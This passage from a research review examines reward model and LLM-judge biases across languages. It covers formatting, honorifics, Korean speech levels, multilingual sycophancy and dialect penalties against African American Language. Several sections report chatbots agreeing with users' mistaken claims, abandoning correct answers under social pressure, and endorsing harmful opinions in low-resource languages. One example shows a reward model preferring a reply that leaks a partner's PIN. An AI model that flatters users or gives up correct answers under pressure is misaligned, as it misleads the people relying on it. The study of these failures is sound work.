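The adjustments did not improve the ranking's agreement with the outside tests. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation with the other six benchmarks, although all seven of its changes were small enough to be due to chance. Agreement with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) rose slightly, but LMArena's ranking also comes from votes.

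One likely reason is that better models also format more. A model's average use of bold type, lists and headings correlated at 0.60 with its raw rating, so adjusting for style can remove some of the credit a model earned for good answers. The comparison is incomplete because each benchmark covered only 10 to 38 of the models, and the Epoch index doesn't include GPT-5.3 or that version of Mistral Medium. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that an ideal reward model for French would ignore length and formatting altogether. Finding out how much of the effect is bias would require an experiment that showed voters the same content with and without formatting.

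### An earlier comparison in Indian languages

An older study, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), compared how people and an LLM judged the same answers in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. It collected answers from 30 language models to questions written by native speakers, 20 per language. Three native speakers and GPT-4 then judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers. The human judges worked for Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities, so they were very different from typical chatbot arena users.

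Both people and GPT-4 slightly favoured the longer answer, and people had a slightly stronger preference. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suggest that very long answers often contained gibberish, because the models of the time wrote these languages poorly.

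By this measure, GPT-4 favoured long answers in Indian languages no more than the speakers did, and if anything slightly less, so a correction that removed its preference would have moved it further from them. But the analysis didn't control for quality, so GPT-4 and the speakers may both have chosen longer answers because better models wrote them. The speakers also declared more ties than GPT-4, which makes the two rates harder to compare.

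The results pool all ten languages, which could hide differences between them. A difference of 50 words also represents more content in Tamil or Malayalam than in Hindi, because those languages often use one word where Hindi uses several. Watts and colleagues read some of the choices and noticed that people liked answers that were well formatted, gave examples and used colloquial language.

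## Do reward models treat politeness and honorifics differently across languages?

No study appears to have directly measured whether reward models treat politeness and honorifics differently across languages. As of December 2026, a search of arXiv, where most papers in this field appear, found no study that gave a reward model the same answer in honorific and plain forms and compared the scores. The closest studies test whether LLM judges recognise Korean speech levels, how language models use honorifics in Hindi and Bengali, and whether courteous wording affects preferences in English. These studies don't show which forms a reward model would favour.

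Marks and colleagues invented a list of 52 reward model biases in 2025 for research on auditing language models. One is that reward models penalise formal Japanese even where it is socially expected. *Diff Mining* (2026) reprints some of the list in an appendix. These invented biases could easily be mistaken for measurements of real reward models.

### Optional courtesy and obligatory grammar

English speakers mostly make a request polite by adding or changing words. "Send me the file" becomes "Could you send me the file when you have a moment?" A plain statement needs no such change, so a speaker can say "It's raining" to a child, a friend or a judge.

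German speakers have to choose between two words for "you", the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*, and the verb changes to match. They can often avoid the choice by not addressing the listener. Hindi has a similar choice of pronoun, which also applies to people who aren't present. In an example from *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a Hindi speaker saying "She is a doctor" has to choose between *ve chikitsak hain*, with honorific forms, and *vaha chikitsak hai*, without them.

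In Korean, the verb ending reflects the speaker's relationship to the listener, so even a remark about the weather involves a choice. All three of these sentences mean "It's raining":

| Speech level | Korean | Word by word | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hae (casual) | 비가 와 (*bi-ga wa*) | rain-[subject] come-[casual] | Close friends and family |
| Haeyo (informal polite) | 비가 와요 (*bi-ga wa-yo*) | rain-[subject] come-[polite] | Everyday conversation |
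| Hapsyo (formal polite) | 비가 옵니다 (*bi-ga o-mnida*) | rain-[subject] come-[formal polite] | First meetings, safety alerts, formal reports |

Japanese also marks politeness on the verb. Its honorific system, *keigo*, has respectful forms for the other person's actions and humble forms for the speaker's own. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should We Respect LLMs?* that misusing these forms can come across as rude. For example, a shop assistant who used a humble form for a customer's action would be treating the customer as lower in status.

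In English, researchers can add a courteous phrase to an answer and measure how much the score rises. A Korean answer already has a speech level, so there is no neutral version to start from. Researchers can instead test which level scores higher and whether that changes with the relationship between the speakers. They also have to control for length, since the hapsyo sentence in the table has six characters, counting the space, and the casual one has four.

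### Courtesy has little influence in English preference data

The available evidence on politeness and preferences comes from English. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed HH-RLHF, an English dataset from Anthropic with about 169,000 pairs of answers. Politeness markers were almost equally common in the chosen and rejected answers, and their correlation with being chosen was practically zero (about −0.007). This result describes annotators' choices, not reward model scores.

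Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. For each pair of answers, they measured how strongly models that had not been trained on that pair favoured the annotator's choice. They then estimated how much various differences between the two answers helped to predict the strength of that preference. Politeness contributed about a seventh as much as length and complexity on PRISM, and about a third as much on Community Alignment.

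If these reward models had strongly favoured polite answers, they would have done well when annotators chose the politer answer and badly when annotators chose the less polite one, so politeness would have predicted their success well. Politeness contributed little to predicting their success, which suggests that their politeness bias is weak, at least for the differences that occur in these datasets.

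Those differences may be small, because chatbots are nearly always courteous. A rude answer could still strongly affect a reward model's score. The results are also associations, since Verhoeven and colleagues didn't rewrite answers to vary their politeness. The politeness ratings came from an automatic classifier.

We can't infer much about Korean or Japanese from either result. An English reader may not notice a missing "please", but the wrong speech level in Korean can affect every sentence of an answer. A reward model may not learn much about speech levels from Korean preference data if both answers in a pair usually use the same one. It could then pick up a preference for one level from the rest of its training, even though no annotator expressed that preference.

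### LLM judges often accept the wrong Korean speech level

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), at the Korean university KAIST and the carmaker BMW, tested whether LLM judges can recognise speech levels. Their paper, *LoCar*, develops an evaluation for in-car assistants, which manufacturers want to keep to a fixed level. The researchers assigned a level to each of 251 answers, and three people judged whether the answer kept to it. The researchers then compared the majority verdict with those of eight LLM judges.

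| Assigned level | Judges' agreement with people | With a check of verb endings | Agreement among people (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hae | 81% | 91% | 0.95 |
| Haeyo | 71% | 93% | 0.80 |
| Hapsyo | 56% | 97% | 0.65 |
| Average | 69% | 94% | – |

The judges often confused haeyo with hapsyo, the two polite levels. People also agreed with one another least about hapsyo, though still far more often than by chance.

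To check verb endings, a language model splits the answer into sentences and a program looks at how each one ends. A sentence ending in *-yo*, for example, belongs to haeyo, so an answer containing one doesn't count as hapsyo. If every sentence passes, the LLM judge decides.

The check can only reject answers, so the improvement must come from answers that the judges had wrongly accepted. Without it, three of the eight judges agreed with people on just 39% of the hapsyo answers. A judge that accepted everything would get the same result, because people accepted 21 of the 54 answers. With the check added, all three agreed with people every time, so they had apparently been accepting every answer as hapsyo, whatever its endings. Two of the three were Korean-made models, so being made in Korea didn't guarantee that a judge could do this task.

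The best judge on hapsyo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people 81% of the time without the check. None of the eight judges was a leading model by late 2026, and newer models may do better.

An evaluator that can't tell haeyo from hapsyo can't reliably reward the right level, so it would do little to correct a policy that used haeyo where hapsyo was required. This matters for training because the 11 language models that Jeong and colleagues tested as assistants often confused the same two levels in their own answers.

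But Jeong and colleagues had the judges identify levels, not choose the better answer, so the confusion doesn't show which level an evaluator favours. A judge that accepts both levels as hapsyo might still rate one higher, perhaps because that level resembles the edited prose in the judge's training data. A classifier reward model outputs a score without labelling the level, and that score could vary with the endings even if a judge built on the same language model would mislabel them.

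### Uneven honorifics in Hindi and Bengali

A human baseline for honorifics has to allow for differences between languages and disagreement within each one. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles, each about a single person, animal, deity or fictional character. They found honorific forms in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. GPT-4o labelled the forms, matching native speakers' labels on 85% of a Bengali sample and 93% of a Hindi one.

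Honorific use also depended on who the article was about. The reported ratios work out to honorifics in about 82% of Hindi articles about male figures and 68% of those about female figures. The gap was much smaller in Bengali, at about 88% and 85%. Articles in both languages used honorifics less often for children, foreigners and people with bad reputations.

A reward model that matched Hindi Wikipedia perfectly would therefore favor less respectful forms for women than for men. As with sycophancy, a developer may not want to reproduce everything in the human baseline. There may also be no single baseline, since native-speaking experts in a small follow-up sometimes chose different forms for the same person.

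Mukherjee and colleagues also had six language models write or translate short texts about people with various characteristics. The models' use of honorifics differed from Wikipedia's and varied with the task. When the prompt described someone without naming them, for example, GPT-4o's choice of honorifics depended less on the person's fame, age and gender than Wikipedia's did.

A writer has to choose a suitable level of politeness and then keep to it. In *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice*, Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on formal applications and dialogues in Bengali (Bangla). Formal documents require *apni* for "you", while *tumi* is for peers and younger people. Models without extra training sometimes switched between the two within one document.

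Human evaluators rated these untrained models' texts 2.15 out of 5 for cultural fit, a criterion that included the choice between *apni* and *tumi*. The rating rose to 3.50 when the prompt spelled out the required format. Shuvo and colleagues don't report honorific errors separately, so it's unclear how much these errors lowered the rating. The team also discarded about 23% of the examples it collected from Bengali educational websites because of inconsistent register or broken structure.

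These studies measure what language models write, which is only indirect evidence about reward models. A language model might mix *apni* and *tumi* because a reward model didn't penalise the mixing, or because its training data contained too little formal Bengali.

### The user's tone is a separate matter

Some research on politeness varies the prompt instead of the answer. Yin and colleagues wrote prompts at eight levels, from very polite to rude, in English, Chinese and Japanese. On English exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 60.0 with the politest prompts and 51.9 with the rudest. On Japanese questions, it did best at the second-rudest level (52.0) and worst at the rudest (44.8). The models they tested are now old, but *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), which tested five models in three languages, including Hindi and Spanish, similarly found that no single level of politeness produced the best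 answers everywhere.

These results show how a user's tone affects the answers a model writes, but not whether a reward model scores polite answers higher. They suggest that a test of reward models should use answers written in advance, since changing the prompt's politeness could also change the content of the answers.

### How to test a preference for honorifics

The missing experiment would use minimal pairs that differ only in honorific level, and each prompt would have to state who is speaking to whom. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes Japanese test items that could be adapted for this. One type describes a relationship, such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager, and offers several verb forms that mean the same thing but differ in register. Researchers could complete the utterance with each form and score the results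 with a reward model.

The closest existing test on reward models, *Rejected Dialects* (2025), compared the scores of answers that matched the prompt's dialect with the scores of answers that didn't. But with honorifics, matching the user's register isn't always right. Yin and colleagues note that Japanese shop staff reply politely even to customers who speak casually. A reward model that scored casual replies to these customers higher would be wrong, so the prompt has to state the speakers' relationship.

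Each pair should appear in a formal setting and a casual one. If the gap is the honorific version's score minus the plain version's, two averages separate a general liking for honorifics from an ability to adapt:

general preference = (gap in formal setting + gap in casual setting) / 2

sensitivity to the relationship = (gap in formal setting − gap in casual setting) / 2

Suppose that a reward model scores the honorific version 1.2 points higher in a message to a client and 0.8 points higher in a message to a close friend. Its general preference for honorifics, the average of the two gaps, is 1.0, and its sensitivity to the relationship, half the difference between them, is only 0.2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it predicts that readers would prefer the honorific version 77% of the time for the client and 69% for the friend. A test that included only business letters would miss that the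 model also favors honorifics between close friends.

Native speakers would provide the baseline by rating the same texts. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) show how to collect such ratings. They used Japanese emails written by learners and native speakers' rewrites of those emails. Each of 1,536 native speakers read one email and rated its writer on a scale from 1 to 5, and six LLM judges rated the same emails.

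People rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for competence and education, and 0.49 lower for warmth and trustworthiness. All six judges also rated the learners lower on all three, but their gaps for warmth and trustworthiness were all smaller than the human gap, at 0.38 or less. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.95 for fluency, close to the human gap, and 0.62 for competence and education, slightly larger than the human gap.

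The study doesn't isolate the effect of honorifics, because the native versions also corrected grammar and wording. But it does show why one overall rating isn't enough. A plain form might make a writer seem both friendlier and less respectful, and a judge could notice only one of these effects. Native speakers in the honorific test should therefore rate warmth and respect separately, and also choose the version that better suits the relationship. They should vary in age and background, given how the Hindi and Bengali experts disagreed.

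Two more versions of each answer would make the results easier to interpret. One could switch levels halfway through, to show whether the reward model penalises the inconsistency that Shuvo and colleagues found. The other could keep the right level but contain a factual error. If a reward model deducted 2 points for the error and 0.1 for the wrong level, while native speakers considered the two equally serious, it would be underweighting honorifics. Comparing the two deductions also accounts for differences in score scale between languages.

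## Do reward models favour agreement with the user more in some languages?

Chatbots agree with users more readily in some languages than in others, but the languages vary with the chatbot and the test. It is unknown whether reward models also favour agreement more in some languages, because nobody appears to have measured this outside English. The multilingual evidence comes from finished chatbots and, to a lesser extent, from human annotators' choices.

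### Preference data, reward models and policies

A user might write in Portuguese that antibiotics cure colds and ask which one to take. One reply agrees with the claim and another corrects it. Researchers can check which reply annotators preferred, which one a reward model scores higher, or which kind a policy generates.

Annotators' preferences, the reward model's scores and the trained policy's behaviour may not match. Annotators might prefer a response that corrects the user, while the reward model generally scores agreement higher because it was trained on thousands of pairs in which the user was right. A policy trained with that reward model might still correct the user, since training also keeps it close to the original model.

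Policies are the easiest of these to test, but the causes of the results are hard to identify. If a policy agrees with a user's mistaken claim about antibiotics, written in Portuguese, it may have learned from a reward model to please users. It may also have learned to agree from its pretraining text, or understand Portuguese too poorly to notice the mistake.

The rest of the prompt also affects how often models agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models in English and found that they wrongly agreed with between 0.2% and 47.9% of users' claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average.

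### More agreement where training data is scarce

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest multilingual test of policies. It covers six open models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, in 38 languages. The prompts expressed opinions on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. The team machine-translated the prompts, and two volunteers per language checked the translations.

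The team paired each prompt with two prewritten replies, one endorsing the user's view and the other refusing or disagreeing, and calculated which was more probable according to the model. They averaged the log-probability over the tokens in each reply to keep length from deciding the result.

The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the endorsing reply had the higher average:

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages nearly absent from chat training |
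|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The last group includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Mistral's rate was 29.2 points higher in this group than in the high-resource languages. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M were no more than a point worse in low-resource languages, but much worse in the last group. Their developers had specifically prepared them for many of the low-resource languages, which suggests that training in a language reduces the problem.

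Shah and colleagues attribute much of the effect to tokenisers that split some languages into many small pieces. They call the results for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M causal evidence, but developers who adapt a tokeniser to Hindi usually add Hindi training text as well, so the effect of the tokeniser is hard to separate from that of the extra text.

The rates may also reflect poor comprehension more than a preference for agreement. A model that understood neither reply would choose roughly at random and have a rate of about 50%. The six rates in the last column average 48%. Poor comprehension would also explain why the topic made little difference. Mistral's rate rose by 28.8 points on safety-critical topics and 29.0 on neutral ones.

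Random choice can't explain all of these results, because several models endorsed harmful prompts more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But an endorsing reply might be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the user, such as repeating words from the prompt. Comparing the same two replies after a prompt that expresses no opinion would help rule this out.

### Agreement with opinions in six languages

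Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, had models write their own replies. They took 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt attributed the opinion to "one of my friends" and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the English prompts into five languages and later classified the replies. These are the shares of opinions that each model agreed with:

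| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 21% | 8% | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 45% | 18% | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11% | 36% | 43% | 43% | 35% | 2% |

Two of the models agreed most often in Arabic, but Gemini agreed more often in French and Chinese. Two models agreed less often in Portuguese than in English. All three models are now old.

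Agreement here isn't necessarily sycophancy. Each opinion belongs to a friend, so agreeing with it is less likely to flatter the user. Some of the opinions also deserve agreement, such as that men and women should have equal rights.

GPT-4o mini accepted 118 opinions in only one language each, 74 of them in Arabic. Across the models, the opinions accepted only in Arabic were mainly anti-feminist or anti-abortion. A model that simply agreed with whatever the user said would also accept the opposite opinions, so accepting mostly conservative ones looks more like a different stance in Arabic, perhaps learned from Arabic text.

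Translation may have changed the meaning of some opinions. In one example, "climate deniers" became *négationnistes du climat* in French, although *négationniste* usually refers to Holocaust deniers. Some differences between languages are also suspiciously large, such as GPT-4o mini disagreeing with 66 opinions in French and none in Spanish. This could be due to the wording of the translated options or to GPT-4o's classification. Fluent speakers checked that classification only in English and Arabic, on 50 replies each.

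### Giving up a correct answer

Neither study shows whether the model would have answered correctly without pressure. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) addressed this by first asking each question without pressure. Three models answered 200 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. Half of the questions were about common misconceptions, and half were exam questions on subjects such as medicine and business.

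The user then challenged each answer in four ways, for example by saying that most people disagreed or that it would mean a lot if the model reconsidered. None of the challenges suggested another answer. The main measure ignores questions that the model got wrong at first:

sycophancy rate = correct answers abandoned / correct answers challenged

| Model and questions | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
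|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, misconceptions | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 68% | 69% | 61% | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, misconceptions | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exams | 63% | 40% | 51% | 44% | 32% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 mini, misconceptions | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| GPT 5.4 mini, exams | 25% | 14% | 23% | 22% | 27% | 30% |

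Qwen gave way to challenges most in English, where it was also most accurate, and least in Japanese. Gentler wording in the Japanese challenges probably doesn't explain this, because Llama abandoned about half of its correct answers when given the same challenges. Limited exposure to a language probably doesn't explain Qwen's resistance either, since its second-lowest rates are in Chinese and a Chinese company developed it. Its preference training may have taught it to defer mainly in English, but this experiment can't show that.

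GPT was the steadiest of the three models, and Pokharel and Agrawal describe it as holding firm in every language, but it still abandoned between 14% and 30% of its correct answers. When the user flatly stated that the answer was incorrect, GPT abandoned 39% of its correct answers on misconceptions and 48% on exam questions.

Counting every change of answer as sycophancy would have included corrections. Llama changed its answer in 65% of the trials on misconceptions, but nearly two-thirds of those changes were from wrong answers. Across the three models, 40 to 45% of the changes from a wrong answer led to the right one.

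Even this measure doesn't control for knowledge completely, because a correct answer can be a guess. Llama got 44% of the Japanese exam questions right. A model that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest among four options would get the same result:

25% + 75% / 4 ≈ 44%

About 19 of every 44 correct answers would then be lucky guesses, which a model can reasonably abandon when someone questions them. The problem is smaller for GPT, which got at least 73% right in every language.

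### Why the results differ

The choice of models can't explain all of the disagreement, because two of the studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Shah and colleagues found that Qwen was more sycophantic in languages that were less common in its training data, while Pokharel and Agrawal found it most sycophantic in English.

These findings are compatible. Shah and colleagues compared groups of languages, and their high-resource group includes Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The average for that group does not show the differences between widely used languages that the other two studies measured. Qwen could endorse opinions more often in Khmer than in Spanish and also abandon correct answers more often in English than in Japanese.

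The studies also handle gaps in a model's knowledge differently. When a model can't interpret the text in Shah and colleagues' test, its rate moves towards 50%, which is higher than most models' rates in well-supported languages. Pokharel and Agrawal's calculation usually excludes questions the model can't answer correctly. Aldahlawi and colleagues asked mostly about matters of opinion, which often have no correct answer to check first, so their results can mix sycophancy with differences in the model's own stance.

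The user's register may also affect the results. In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) varied the credentials users stated and how formally they wrote, in English and several varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. Some models were swayed more by sophisticated language than by stated expertise. Sycophancy also differed significantly between varieties of the same language, so a result for "Spanish" may depend on the variety tested. But each family of models was most easily swayed on much the same subjects across languages.

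### What annotators preferred

If reward models learn sycophancy from people, it should be visible in preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for it in Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF. An LLM judge found exchanges in which the user had made a claim, assessed whether the claim was valid, and rated each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The team then compared the ratings of preferred and rejected replies:

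| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment, all languages | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |
| Community Alignment, English only | 16.5% | 67.8% | 15.7% | +0.7 |

The samples from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena were effectively all English. For Community Alignment, the paper gives separate figures for English but not for French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Subtracting the English comparisons from the total leaves those four languages combined, where preferred replies were more agreeable in about 15.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 13.7%, a gap of 1.8 points.

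That is only about a point more than in English, a difference chance alone could produce. So there is no sign that annotators working in the other four languages, as a group, liked agreement more than those working in English. A weak or opposite preference in Italian could still hide a strong one in Hindi.

Much of the agreement that annotators liked was deserved. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the gap was over 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. Inappropriate agreement made less difference. It appeared only in the preferred reply in 10.9% of Chatbot Arena comparisons and only in the rejected reply in 8.8%. The figures were 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment.

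When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, annotators favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but leaned slightly the other way in Community Alignment, by 2.3 points. *ELEPHANT*, a 2026 benchmark that counts excessive protection of the user's self-image as sycophancy, also found that preference datasets reward sycophancy, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences it found as small.

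These gaps depend on how well the judge recognises agreement. It matched the majority view of three people on 92% of 299 test replies, and all of its errors were false positives. When the team repeated the analysis with two other LLM judges, the three often disagreed about which reply in a pair was more agreeable (kappas of 0.29 to 0.41), but all three found the smallest gap in Community Alignment.

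The judge received English instructions for every language and might mistake a tactful, indirect correction in Hindi for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that the social consequences of disagreeing vary between cultures.

### Collection seems to matter more than language

The gap differs by about 10 points between two English datasets, HH-RLHF and the English part of Community Alignment. Within Community Alignment, it differs by only about one point between English and the other languages. How a dataset was collected therefore seems to matter more than its language, at least for these five.

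Part of the difference comes from the candidate replies. Community Alignment's replies vary in the values they express, but the two replies in most pairs are equally agreeable, so annotators often couldn't choose a more agreeable one. Excluding these ties makes the comparison fairer, and the difference shrinks but remains. Annotators then chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with 51% in Community Alignment's English part and 53% in its other languages.

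The datasets also cover different subjects. Users made claims about their own character or abilities in 37% of the Community Alignment examples, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. But even for valid factual claims, the gap was 4.1 points in Community Alignment, far smaller than in the other two datasets.

The annotators' role may explain some of what remains. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies that support or challenge their own claims, so they may dislike being corrected. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about diverse values, which may have made them judge more carefully.

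If a developer took its English preference data from a chatbot arena and its Hindi data from paid annotators, its reward model could therefore favour agreement more in English, even if speakers of both languages felt the same about being corrected.

### What this means for reward models

Preference data can't show how sycophantic a reward model will be. Annotators had a modest overall preference for agreement, yet Fein and colleagues found that even the best reward model they tested often favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer one possible reason. If users in the data are usually right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

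An evaluator's instructions can also introduce sycophancy. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an LLM judge, using 20 pairs of scoring instructions. In each pair, one set emphasised a value such as empathy or courtesy, and the other emphasised its opposite. The instructions for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

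Policies trained with a judge that emphasised a value inappropriately agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judge emphasised the opposite. The rate was higher with the value emphasised for all 20 values, but the team had picked values likely to cause sycophancy. Another 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results. The evaluation was in English. A judge might interpret "courtesy" differently when scoring Japanese, but that remains untested.

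*Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2026) used a reward that explicitly penalised agreement with misleading users. This reduced sycophancy, and the benefit carried over across 11 languages. However, the reward was a formula that relied on knowing when the user was misleading, so the result doesn't show what a reward model learns from people's choices.

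The score shifts that Zhou and colleagues measured also don't show whether reward models favour agreement more in some languages, since a shift may raise the scores of agreeable replies and corrections equally. But a reward model that is worse at spotting errors in Greek than in English could be more sycophantic in Greek, even if its preference for agreement were no stronger there.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for agreeing with the user in both English and Greek, but deducts 2 points for a factual error in English and only 0.8 in Greek. A reply that endorses the user's mistake then scores 1 point below a correction in English and 0.2 points above it in Greek. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its predicted chance of being preferred is 27% in English and 55% in Greek.

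A direct test could reuse Pokharel and Agrawal's translated questions and challenges. After each challenge, a reward model would score one reply that keeps the correct answer and another that switches to a wrong one. The questions would have to be the same in every language, because sycophancy varies greatly with the subject. In tests by Fein and colleagues, Skywork-Llama-8B was sycophantic on 51% of maths questions but on only 12% of questions in another English set.

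The test should include only questions that the reward model gets right in every language when there is no challenge, and should record how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the wrong one before the challenge. If the model switched to the wrong answer more often in Greek only because this margin was smaller there, the remedy would be to make it better at recognising errors in Greek. If it switched more often despite an equal margin, it would be favouring agreement itself more strongly in Greek.

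## Do reward models penalise dialects?

Reward models score answers in African American Language well below the same answers in mainstream American English when a program converted them from one dialect to the other. When people wrote both versions, some models score the African American Language version higher and others score the mainstream version higher. All of this direct evidence concerns English. The available studies of Arabic and German dialects tested language models, not reward models.

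Comparing dialects is a more precise test of bias than comparing languages. A Greek answer and its English original differ in script, token count and almost every word, and any of these could affect the score. Two varieties of English share a script and most of their vocabulary, so researchers can keep the meaning nearly fixed while changing the social group that the wording suggests.

African American Language (AAL), which many papers call African American English or AAVE, has its own consistent grammar. For example, speakers can leave out "is" where mainstream English requires it. People who don't speak AAL often hear such forms as mistakes, or even as rude. If preference annotators react this way, a reward model could learn from their preferences to penalise these forms. Its training data could also contain too little AAL for it to score AAL accurately.

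### Rewriting a benchmark in African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* started from the English benchmark RewardBench and dropped the examples containing code, which left 1,843. A program then rewrote each prompt and both answers. It first applied ten grammar rules, which turned "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and then respelled words to imitate pronunciation.

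AAL speakers had checked these rules in earlier work. They judged each grammar rule acceptable at least 91% of the time. They rated respelled social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

The researchers tested 12 classifiers and five implicit reward models, with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. All 17 picked the better answer less often in the African American Language (AAL) version. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

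Some of the changed verdicts concern safety. In mainstream English, one model correctly preferred a refusal to reveal the partner's PIN, but in AAL it preferred the answer "1234". Other changes may be caused by the program, which turned the correct answer to "Divide 45 by 9" into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." Without "is", the two numbers run together, and a person might not recognise that answer as correct either.

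### Which variety scores higher

Accuracy is measured by comparing two answers in the same variety. To find out whether reward models score one variety higher than the other, the researchers compared the scores of the mainstream and AAL versions of each text. They report Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation, so that reward models with different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

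They also scored 2,365 pairs that people had written, mostly tweets in AAL with a mainstream version of each. These texts had no prompts, so the reward models received an empty one. In this table, positive values of d favour mainstream English:

| Reward model | Accuracy lost in AAL (points) | d, program's rewriting | d, human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 4 | 0.87 | −0.26 |
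| FsfairX | 2 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| BTRM | 7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| SOLAR (implicit) | 5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat (implicit) | 6 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Average of all 17 | 4 | 0.68 | −0.07 |

All 17 models favoured mainstream English on the program's texts. On the human-written pairs, six did, nine favoured AAL, and two had no clear preference. The three strongest preferences for AAL came from implicit reward models. Their scores depend on how training changed the probability of a text, which is hard to interpret for a tweet with no prompt.

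Reward models with a stronger preference for mainstream English didn't necessarily lose more accuracy. RM-Mistral-7B had the strongest preference but lost only 2 points, while BTRM had one of the weaker preferences and lost 7. As with score shifts between languages, a penalty that falls equally on both answers doesn't change which one scores higher.

Zhou and colleagues found high scores in languages with less training text, and they suggest this is because reward models lack a strict standard for those languages. If so, the low scores for AAL are compatible with their result, because a reward model does have a strict standard for English and may count AAL grammar as a series of errors.

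### The mirroring test

To test whether reward models favour AAL answers when the user writes in AAL, the researchers paired each prompt with both the mainstream and AAL versions of the answer. All 17 models preferred the mainstream answer after both kinds of prompt. The average d was 0.62 after mainstream prompts and 0.57 after AAL prompts, where it ranged from 0.34 to 0.85.

The arithmetic proposed earlier for honorific levels separates a general preference from an ability to adapt:

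general preference for mainstream answers = (0.62 + 0.57) / 2 ≈ 0.6

sensitivity to the user's variety = (0.62 − 0.57) / 2 ≈ 0.03

These figures are rough because the standard deviation may differ between the two conditions. Even so, the user's dialect made almost no difference to which answer the reward models scored higher. A policy trained with one of them would have an incentive to answer everyone in mainstream English.

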